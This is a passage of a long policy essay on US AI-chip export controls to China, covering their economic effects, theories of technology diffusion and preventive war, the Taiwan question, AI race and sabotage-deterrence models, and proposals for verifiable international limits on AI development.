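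More research does not always produce replacements for the controlled goods. The affected companies' total imports of these goods, from all countries, fell by 55%, so other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. Patent counts cannot show whether Chinese suppliers filled it or the buyers went without. Chinese government policy may also explain part of the increase in research. In 2006 the government had adopted a fifteen-year plan to promote "indigenous innovation", with money for chips and other strategic technologies. If it favored the same goods that the American rule controlled, some of the new research would have happened without the rule.

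Chinese companies are hurt badly when the US government puts them on its Entity List. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared listed Chinese companies with others from 2012 to 2024. A listing cut revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, but had no significant effect on solvency. These figures may overstate the loss to China, because a listed company can move business to a new firm with another name, and the data do not track such moves. Even so, they are in tension with the Internet Governance Project's claim that controls cost American companies more than Chinese ones. That claim rests on estimates of lost market value: $158 billion for American companies and $18 billion for their Chinese targets.

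Albertson and colleagues also cite several studies in which listed companies applied for more patents or became more research-intensive. Research intensity is research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise just because revenue falls. If a company lost 58% of its revenue and kept its research budget the same, its research intensity would rise 2.4-fold.

Chinese chip factories responded to American export controls by buying more machines abroad, which was quicker than inventing their own. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research center, tracked monthly trade up to August 2024. They found that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21% but raised other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. Equipment exports from the European Union more than doubled.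 The controls had no significant effect on American equipment exports, so these purchases came on top of purchases of American machines. They also made China more dependent on European and Japanese suppliers, which gave these American allies more leverage over it.

### Whether Beijing would have done it anyway

Defenders of the controls accept that China is replacing American suppliers, but deny that the controls are the main reason. China set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls. A second fund of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The 2019 fund is weaker evidence, since Washington cut off Huawei that year. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely "isn't realistic" given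 decades of Chinese industrial policy.

The funds show that Beijing wanted its own industry, but paying a company to make chips is easier than persuading hundreds of private companies to use them while better ones are on sale. The controls solved that second problem for Beijing. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that they are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent push for self-sufficiency. CSIS has also published the case for restricting sales anyway, which Export Compliance Daily (2024) summarizes with an analogy. If the United States let China buy its nuclear submarines, American companies would earn large profits for a while, and China would take the submarines apart and learn to build them. On this view, Washington should stop trying to change China's goals and instead make them as expensive and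 complicated to reach as it can.

Beijing's behavior since 2025 supports the view of the defenders of the controls that Huawei would have had a protected market even without an American ban. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing discouraged or blocked most of the purchases. Huang could answer that Beijing had by then learned from three years of changing American rules not to rely on American chips, and that it might have let companies keep buying them if the controls had never begun. Either way, an offer to sell no longer seems enough to restore China's dependence.

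The two sides disagree less about the long term than they seem to. James Sanders of CNAS, who thinks the controls are working, told The Cipher Brief that China "will likely eventually be able" to build a fully domestic AI chip industry. Rasser describes the controls as a way to buy time. Neither expects the controls to hold for decades. They disagree with Huang about whether slowing Chinese progress for a few years is worth ending up with a stronger Huawei. The answer depends largely on whether those years are decisive, as people who expect AI to take over AI research believe.

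### Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies

The diffusion argument does not depend on China making better chips. Its main theorist is Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who set it out in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

Ding thinks the gains from the most important inventions go to the country that adopts them most widely, which need not be the one that invented them. Economists call these inventions general-purpose technologies, and the usual examples are steam power, electricity and computing. Such a technology can keep improving for a long time and has uses in most industries, but it brings these gains only when those industries change their equipment, skills and ways of working to suit it. The changes take decades, so the gains arrive late, and they are spread across the whole economy. Ding thinks many accounts of how great powers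 rise misdescribe these inventions because they concentrate on leading sectors, in which a country invents something important, dominates the new industry that grows from it, and collects the profits while its lead lasts.

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions, including the one from about 1870 to 1914. Britain was the leading industrial power at the start, and Germany looked like a strong challenger. German chemists were the best in the world, and German companies came to make most synthetic dyes. The United States came out on top, though Germany should have done so if leading sectors decided such contests.

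Ding traces the American rise to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. With good enough machine tools, a factory could make parts so nearly identical that any would fit without being filed by hand. American gunmakers were doing this by the middle of the century. Mechanics then carried the method to sewing machines, later to bicycles, and finally to cars. Britain had invented many of the most important machine tools, and its best engineers were as good as any. But the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers, in its new land-grant colleges and technical institutes. Its engineers also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, which made it easier to use one factory's methods in another. The full benefit came some fifty years after the gunmakers had shown what the method could do.

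If AI follows this pattern, a lag of six or twelve months between countries' best models will hardly matter in a process that takes decades. The countries that gain most will be those with many people who can fit AI into hospitals, factories and offices, and with close links between AI companies and everyone else. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that smaller models for particular uses can be valuable without the most advanced chips, and that spreading AI widely matters as much as producing the best model.

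The theory does not predict that China will win. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its own economy. If that remains true, the United States could keep its advantage even after Chinese models catch up.

### Who uses AI more

China and the United States appear to have similar shares of people who use generative AI. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the official surveys of internet use, estimated that more than 700 million people in China, about half the population, had used it by the end of June 2026, Tao reports. In the United States, a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming in August 2025 found that about 55% of adults under 65 used it. The two figures come from different years and cover different age groups, so they cannot establish which country is ahead. In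 both, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe also counts the same as an engineer who has rebuilt a production line around AI, though Ding's theory is about the second kind of use.

Wide use of AI also requires chips. The United States has six to nine times as much compute as China for about a quarter of the people, or somewhere between 25 and 37 times as much per person. The real difference is smaller because American data centers also serve many foreign customers, but a country short of chips still has to ration AI by price, quality or waiting time. The diffusion argument therefore gives less reason to dismiss the controls than its supporters suppose.

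China's chip shortage should hurt most in the newest and most demanding uses, and less in routine work. Chen Jing, of China's Technology and Strategy Research Institute, says that chips from Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon can already run existing models for many purposes. Sanders also points out that the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability falls over time. If a hospital needs a model that reads scans reliably, the chips to run it will cost less each year, whatever happens to the best models.

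### Whether AI will spread like electricity

Ding's historical cases all involve technologies that people had to install, learn and improve. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s gained little at first, because many put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners, architects and electricians had learned to give each machine its own small motor and rearrange the floor to suit the work.

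AI might do much of that work itself. A model that can do an engineer's job could study how a company operates, write the software that connects its systems, and teach the staff to use it. Unlike electricity, it could also help design its own successor. Parrack estimates that an American laboratory's lead could grow by nearly eleven months a year if nothing leaked. A country that spread older models widely would then soon be spreading models well behind the leader's. Adoption would still matter, but it would no longer make up for being behind.

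Some uses of AI hardly need wide adoption. One intelligence agency with a model that is very good at finding flaws in software could break into another country's networks, even if no farm or hospital at home had used it. The Internet Governance Project doubts that such advantages decide conflicts. It cites the American war with Iran, in which the United States had better chips, aircraft and intelligence but could neither force the Iranian government to surrender nor keep the Strait of Hormuz open. This is evidence that a modest lead in chips does not decide a conflict, but it is less useful for judging a lead that grows every year, which no country has yet had.

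Ding's side can also argue that much of the delay in adopting a technology comes from regulation and contracts rather than engineering. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and insurers before it changes how it treats patients, and a factory has contracts with its workers and suppliers. A better model can shorten a licensing procedure only if the authorities allow it. AI could therefore spread through software companies in months but take decades to spread through medicine or construction.

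### A lead that changes sides

China could also pull ahead, because its strengths matter more as AI moves from software into the physical economy.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Since 2022 it has been linking its eastern provinces, where most of the data is, with western ones that have energy to spare. By the end of 2025 the data centers on this network had 80% of the country's computing capacity, according to the Internet Governance Project. Plentiful power is of limited use while chips are scarce. But if China could make as many AI chips as it wanted, it could match American compute even if each chip needed twice as much electricity to do the same work, as long as its data centers had twice as much electricity. If American data centers were short of power by then, better chips would not be enough to keep the American lead.

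China also has far more robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, and about 34,000 in the United States. Chinese factories account for about 28% of world manufacturing by value, and American factories for about 17%.

Davidson's growth equation, in which a bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, would then favor China. If growth comes from factories and robots producing more factories and robots, manufacturing output is a better starting point for the equation than total output, and China's is about 1.65 times America's. To match China's initial growth rate, American AI would have to make each unit of US factory output about 1.65 times as good at producing more as each unit of China's. China would only need models that can run factories, and models a year behind the best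 might be good enough.

The comparison changes again if the United States competes alongside the European Union, Japan and South Korea, because together they manufacture considerably more than China.

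## The case that a lasting gap makes conflict more likely

Some people who think the American lead could last also think a lasting lead would be dangerous. A government that expects to be much weaker in ten years than it is today has a reason to settle its disputes now, by force if necessary. China could be in that position if the American lead compounds. Others reply that states attack when they think they can win, so a large and obvious lead would keep the peace. Political scientists developed both arguments long before anyone applied them to AI.

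### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If both knew how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments sometimes fail to do this. Part of his answer is that each side keeps its true strength secret and has reason to exaggerate it, so the other may not believe its claims. The rest is what he calls the commitment problem. No court or police force can hold a powerful state to its promises, so a deal that both sides prefer to war can fail because one of them will later have a reason to break it.

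Suppose one state is getting stronger and another weaker. The rising state does not want a war while it is still vulnerable, so it would promise to be generous later. But once it is strong, it can demand more, and the other side will have to give way. The declining state can foresee this. Fearon stresses that neither government needs to be greedy or to misunderstand the other, and that the declining state need not expect an attack. It fears having to accept worse terms in peacetime.

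He illustrates this with Germany in 1914. German leaders thought that Russian military power was growing dangerously fast and that a stronger Russia would push Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, out of the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

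Some simple numbers show how the problem works. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. Each values the next period's prize at 0.9 of this period's, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war takes all of it, and fighting costs each side 1. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning today and a 0.1 chance from the next period on. For that state:

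- fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4;
- fighting later is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0.

Fighting will later be worth nothing to the declining state, so the rising state will then be able to keep the whole prize without provoking a war. The most it can credibly offer for peace is all of today's prize, worth 1, and nothing after that. The declining state therefore prefers war, which is worth 4 to it. Both states would prefer an equal split forever, worth 5 to each, to war. But the rising state could break that agreement in the next period at no risk, so the declining state can't rely on its promise to share.

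Suppose instead that the weaker state's chance of winning was 0.1 all along. Fighting today is worth 0, so any share of the prize is better. This state is as weak as the other one will become, but it gains nothing by fighting sooner. In this model, even a very wide gap can cause a war only if it is still widening.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, published on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI. It concludes that the risk of war is significant before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. After that, the gap might be enormous, but it would be too late to prevent it.

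### How fast and how costly

In Fearon's version of the model, even a small decline is enough. With the numbers above, the declining state would fight if its chance of winning were going to fall from 50% to anything below about 43%. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war destroys part of the prize itself, which makes the cost of war matter much more. If *d* is the fraction destroyed and Δ is the fall in the chance of winning, a state that cares about the future nearly as much as the present will fight when

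Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning needed for war |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 30% | more than 43 points |
| 40% | more than 67 points |
| 50% | impossible |

A full-scale war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, could easily destroy more than half of whatever they were fighting over. By this reasoning, no American lead in AI would make such a war worthwhile for China. China would still have a motive to stop the United States in less destructive ways, such as sabotaging data centers or blockading Taiwan. These would be less destructive only if the United States did not escalate.

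The speed of the decline also matters. Powell shows that a decline leads to war only if it is large within a single period, roughly the time until the two sides can next bargain or act. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, losing 40 points at once is enough to cause a war, but losing ten points in each of four periods is not, because at each step the stronger side can still offer enough to make peace worthwhile. A compute gap that AI research widens in twenty months is therefore much more dangerous than one that widens over twenty years, which means the compounding lead that would make American superiority permanent is also the kind most likely to provoke an attack.

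Powell describes another way war can start, even without a shift in power. A state may have to spend heavily every year to deter an attack, and over time this can cost more than a war to remove the threat. If deterrence cost 0.2 a period in the example above, the total would be 2, twice the cost of fighting. A gap that had stopped widening could therefore still be dangerous if the weaker side had to strain its economy to stay safe.

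### Whether clear superiority keeps the peace

The opposing view is that states fight over who will lead, and stop when it is obvious who does. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance after the Cold War would be both durable and peaceful. No other country could expect to beat the United States in a war or a long rivalry, so none would adopt a policy that depended on doing so. Weaker states would do better by siding with the leader than by arming against it, and the leader could keep quarrels among them under control. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this peace was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

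Monteiro agrees in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that one dominant power makes war between great powers impossible, but notes that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of its time at war. The United States was fighting much weaker states, such as Iraq and Serbia, that no rival great power would protect. If he is right, a decisive American lead in AI might prevent war with China but cause more wars with countries that cannot deter the United States.

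Wohlforth describes a world in which one side is already far ahead, and Fearon describes one in which it is still pulling away. Both can be right if the dangerous period comes before the calm one. Anyone counting on the calm has to explain how to get through the earlier period, or show that the United States is already so far ahead in overall power that that period is over. It is hard to argue that the United States is that far ahead of China, which has nuclear weapons, a larger navy by number of ships and the world's largest manufacturing sector.

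### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. The United States therefore had a motive to attack before its lead shrank, whereas in the usual argument about AI the state that is behind has the motive to attack.

Some American officers openly made the case for attacking. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, quotes General Orvil Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, arguing that building a force meant to destroy another country is an act of war. After the nuclear tests at Bikini in 1946, an evaluation board urged a new definition of aggression that would let the United States strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the proposal to President Truman without arguing against it. Marc Trachtenberg, whose work was the subject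 of a roundtable on H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for historians, thinks the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believe.

Preventive war never became policy. The Air Force removed Anderson from his post in 1950 for publicly recommending it, and Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile attributes the rejection of preventive war partly to the American ideal of never striking first.

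But the bomb was also less decisive than people now assume. A 1949 military study concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry without breaking the will to fight, and might unite the population. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, planners expected the Soviet army to then overrun most of Western Europe, and the Allies to have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, as they had against Germany. In Powell's terms, such a war would have destroyed too much for the loss of a monopoly to justify it. The case fits his version of the theory better than Fearon's, in which the destructiveness of war has little effect.

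The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 only partly supports the view that superiority keeps the peace. There was no war, but the United States was not clearly superior either. Monteiro does not count these years as a time of American dominance because Soviet armies offset American atomic bombs. Holloway finds that the monopoly made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, since he feared that any concession would invite more pressure. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb. *NSC 68*, the US government's review of its strategy in April 1950, listed war among four possible courses but favored a faster build-up of Western strength. It admitted that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on the Soviet Union.

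Unlike the declining state in Fearon's model, Stalin could expect to catch up. The first Soviet nuclear test came only four years after Hiroshima. A state that believes the gap will close has reason to wait and avoid provoking anyone while it catches up. Chinese leaders are in a similar position if they expect Huawei and SMIC to succeed. The parallel also suggests that if China starts to close the gap quickly, US leaders will be the ones tempted to act before it is too late.

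### The oil embargo on Japan, 1941

The case that best fits the fear about export controls began in July 1941. Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had just moved troops into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets in response, and officials then refused to release money for any purchase of oil. Japan had been getting about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Its reserves would last perhaps two years, or less if it fought.

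Japanese leaders believed their position was getting worse every month. Their navy was burning oil that it could not replace, and in 1940 Congress had approved a huge expansion of the American fleet. The Japanese navy had about 70% of American strength in late 1941, and its planners expected that figure to fall to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Washington wanted Japan to leave Indochina and China before it would end the embargo. Had Japan agreed, it would have been weaker and still dependent on American oil, which the United States could have cut off again to demand something else.

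Few Japanese commanders expected to win a long war. They hoped to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and then hold out until the Americans tired of fighting. In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes a long and painful debate among Japanese leaders between two bad options. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 even though the American economy was about five times the size of its own. The effect of that larger economy on the naval balance was one of Japan's reasons for acting quickly.

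Defenders of Wohlforth can answer that the United States did not dominate the world in 1941. Germany seemed close to defeating the Soviet Union, and Britain was overextended, so Japan had reason to hope for a favorable settlement. The embargo was also a response to Japan's earlier conquests, and without it Japan would have had fuel for more.

China's situation today differs in ways that weaken the analogy. A navy without oil cannot sail, but a country with too few AI chips can still run its economy and armed forces. Chips also keep working for years instead of being used up like oil. China already makes AI chips, whereas Japan could not have produced much oil at home. Japan could also seize oil abroad, while China probably could not capture a working chip industry by invading Taiwan.

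Dale Copeland argues more generally in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that the prospect of losing trade deters a country from war only while it expects the trade to continue. If it depends heavily on imports and thinks its suppliers are about to cut it off, its dependence becomes a reason to fight. By this account, chip controls were riskiest when China still badly needed American chips and saw the limits tightening. The risk should fall as China needs them less, although the United States also loses leverage.

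### Taiwan

TSMC's factories in Taiwan make about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Beijing considers the island part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. Whether chip controls make an attack more likely depends on what China would gain and lose by attacking, and on whether it thinks its position will improve if it waits.

Export controls reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy the best chips made in Taiwan, a war that stopped the factories there would have hurt them as well as American companies. Taiwanese politicians have called this dependence a "silicon shield." The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that cutting China off weakens the shield, because the destruction of TSMC would then hurt the United States much more than China. Nvidia would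 lose most of its production, while SMIC would go on making Huawei's chips. China could therefore narrow the compute gap without improving its own factories.

But the gap would narrow slowly, because American data centers would keep the chips they already had and TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. An attack would come too late to do much about an American lead that was growing within months.

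An invasion of Taiwan would be unlikely to give China working chip factories. They depend on spare parts, software updates and engineers from abroad, and Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable. *Broken Nest*, a 2021 paper by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. But the export controls weaken this threat by limiting China's access to the chips, because China has less to lose from the plants' destruction if it doesn't rely on them.

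Taiwan is also the kind of territory that, according to Fearon and Powell, states find hardest to bargain over, because whoever controls it becomes stronger. If the United States conceded control of the world's best chip factories, it would be weaker in every later dispute with China. This gives Washington an extra reason to defend the island and makes compromise harder. If TSMC moves more production to the United States, Taiwan will matter less to the balance of power. That could make a concession less damaging to the United States, and would also make American help in a war less certain.

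However, controls may slow the Chinese military's use of AI and so lower its chance of winning a war. Whether this deters Beijing depends on how long it expects the handicap to last. Beijing has a reason to act sooner if it expects the handicap to get worse, but not if a lasting handicap is already in place.

Chip policy probably has little effect on whether China invades Taiwan. China claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips. In March 2021, nineteen months before the first broad chip controls, Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress that China might attack within six years. Bloomberg Economics (2024) estimated that a war would cut Chinese output by about 17% in its first year. Much of that loss would come from broken trade with rich countries, and the chip controls leave most of that trade intact.

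Beijing's refusal of most H200s also suggests that it does not expect a permanent decline. A government that thought it was falling hopelessly behind would probably import every chip it could get. The controls would become a stronger reason for war if China's own chip industry failed while American AI sped up.

### Deterrence by sabotage

China could slow American AI without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage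 the project. They could start with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, move on to open attacks on power plants, and finally bomb the data centers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already the situation, and they want governments to make it more stable. They suggest agreeing on which actions would bring which response, building data centers away from cities, and giving rivals enough information to reassure them. They also support export controls, partly to keep chips from terrorists and other dangerous groups.

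Deterrence of this kind works only if each government believes that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, notices when a rival is getting close to building it, and can do enough damage to stop that rival. The state under attack also has to accept the loss instead of going to war.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected the same month, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Mutual assured destruction works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government would have to strike first at a nuclear-armed rival because of something the rival might be about to invent. It is hard to define what would count as crossing the line, and a country that expects sabotage can spread its computing over many sites or protect it better.

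In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a government could miss a rival's breakthrough or attack a project that was not close to one. Governments can count large data centers by satellite, but they cannot see a more efficient method that way, and DeepSeek surprised many American observers with what it achieved on limited hardware.

A compute gap makes sabotage less useful for balancing power between states. Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10. If each destroys 5 of the other's units, the ratio rises from 9:1 to 17:1. China could do better by hitting the few sites where American companies train their best models, but the United States could do the same to China, which has fewer sites to spare. The weaker side would have more reason to start the sabotage, but also more to lose if it continued.

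An advantage in striking first would make this worse. Fearon and Powell both show that it shrinks the range of settlements either side can safely accept. A cyberattack usually works best before the victim finds the weakness it exploits, so a government that waits may lose its chance. MAIM could prevent a bid for sole control if leaders shared all its assumptions, but it seems just as likely to give them a reason to attack early, on poor evidence.

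### Whether a larger lead makes the leader more careful

A gap could make the world safer. Developers who fear losing a race have a reason to skip safety tests, but a developer with a comfortable lead has time to run them. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its ability minus *s*, and the fastest team wins. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much they mind losing to that rival.

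With two teams that know each other's abilities, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level that is lower by Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can add precautions until these two are equal, which happens at

*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is total (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2, or an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 lowers that to 40%. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. The percentages are not forecasts, but the formula supports both of the usual proposals: widen the gap, or make losing less frightening.

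Export controls increase the lead (Δ), but they may increase enmity (*e*) by at least as large a proportion if China comes to see the United States as an enemy that wants to keep it down permanently. If a policy doubled both, the leader would be no more careful than before.

In the same equilibrium, the follower's safety level is lower than the leader's by Δ, and with total enmity it is zero however large the lead. This does no harm in the model because the follower always loses, but a real follower might get lucky and win, or deploy its dangerous system without winning.

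Economists had studied similar races for patents, in which there is no disaster to avoid. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) that competitors try hardest when they are close together. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a small lead can make the follower give up, but only if the follower cannot jump ahead with a single discovery. A follower in AI may be able to jump ahead by finding or stealing a better method. The leader would then have to keep hurrying even with a large lead.

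The best American developers are much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors. OpenAI cannot slow down just because DeepSeek is a year behind, since it also has to worry about Anthropic and Google. The US government could turn the national lead into time for safety work only by limiting all the leading American developers together.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Abiri (2025), argues that both powers are giving up safety rules to win a lead that will disappear within months because AI spreads so fast. This argument depends on the lead being short. If a lead could last for decades, moving fast would gain much more than Abiri allows, but systems built in a hurry would be no safer.

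### Agreed limits

Fearon's theory suggests that a rising state that cannot make a believable promise to use its strength generously can reduce the danger of war by limiting that strength. He notes that great powers in earlier centuries sometimes let their rivals gain territory as "compensation" for their own conquests, which kept the balance of power steady and removed the motive for preventive war. A limit on the most capable AI would work in a similar way. If the United States stopped at an agreed level and China was a year behind, China would reach that level about a year later, and neither would have to trust the other with overwhelming power.

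Several proposals of this kind appeared in late 2026. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it could pass each limit.

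OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Anyone with access to the model can calculate this single number. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), with his company's figures and an offer to work on the idea. But he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. Using it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, because this can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

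An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. The British government's announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The published aims do not include a limit on capability or compute, so the compact would not by itself stop the gap from widening.

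China has said for years that it wants international rules, but on terms that conflict with the American controls. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports keeping AI under human control but opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. In 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its official warnings about AI have since become stronger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi, says that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

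Both governments could therefore sign a statement that people must stay in control. Agreeing on what happens to the gap would be harder, because a ceiling restricts the leader more than the follower when only the leader is close to it. *NSC 68* similarly argued in 1950 that giving up atomic weapons would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which would keep its larger army. It therefore called for any deal to cover both sides' conventional forces too, and said that no agreement could be expected until Soviet policy had changed drastically. Amodei's position that the democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allows leads to a similar deadlock if Beijing will accept limits only when the controls end.

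### Whether anyone could check compliance

A ceiling removes the fear of being left behind only if each side can see that the other is keeping to it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that verification is probably feasible but would require a great deal of political will and access to the countries under inspection. Inspectors could immediately start on the simplest task, visiting data centers to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, but most of the technical methods need years of work first.

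One such method would verify each chip's location by having it respond to signals from servers in known places. The response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. The chip signs its responses with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could fake the location.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data center could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results match. If the recorded jobs accounted for nearly all the available chip hours, too few would be left for a forbidden training run. Both governments would have to trust the place where inspectors reran the jobs, since it would hold some of their most valuable secrets. Another approach is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links and very slow links to the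 outside. The group can run a model that answers users' questions, but it cannot efficiently join thousands of other chips to train a large model.

Both methods become less reliable as training gets more efficient and easier to spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centers, because sites with about 5,000 chips each could together secretly carry out a large training run.

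To check a limit on ability, such as OpenAI's, inspectors can use special hardware that runs an agreed test on a model without revealing its parameters to them. But a government that wanted to cheat would submit a weaker model and hide the better one, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips. They would do better to confirm that a country is below the limit than to publish how close it is, because in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about each other's abilities take more risks.

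The export controls could help with all this. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer governments have to take part if the chips are concentrated in fewer countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and proposes a treaty that makes chips the reward for joining. Only countries that pass inspections by an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear plants, could import the most advanced chips. He thinks AI chips should be easier to track than nuclear materials, since only one to three companies can do many of the steps in chipmaking.

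China is the most important country for such a treaty to include, but access to chips has become a weak incentive for it to join. Beijing has been turning away H200s that it could have had without any inspections. The incentive weakens further with every AI chip that China makes itself, and foreign inspectors need Beijing's permission to enter the factories that make those chips.

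## How long earlier technology embargoes lasted

Nobody knows how long China will need foreign chips, but earlier embargoes provide some evidence of how long a rival can be kept behind. Governments have withheld technology from rivals since at least the seventeenth century. Some rivals caught up within a few years, and others were still behind when the embargo ended.

### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery

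Eighteenth-century Britain had the world's best textile machines and tried to keep other countries from acquiring the technology. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Anyone who recruited a worker for a foreign employer risked a £500 fine and a year in prison.

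Workers mattered more than machines in spreading the technology. In 1783 a spinning mule, a machine for making fine yarn, arrived in Philadelphia from England. A mechanic who had already built a simpler spinning machine there could not assemble the mule. Jeremy concludes that a new technology had to come with someone who knew it. Some such people did come, including Samuel Slater, who left Derbyshire for America after reading that Pennsylvania had paid another mechanic a premium. By the end of 1790 he had Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning method working in Rhode Island, 21 years after Arkwright patented it.

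Port officials could not easily tell a skilled worker from any other passenger. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) quotes an 1817 letter from a cutler in Boston. When American customs officers asked how he had left England with his tools without swearing a false oath, he answered with a line of satirical verse that blames false oaths on whoever demands them.

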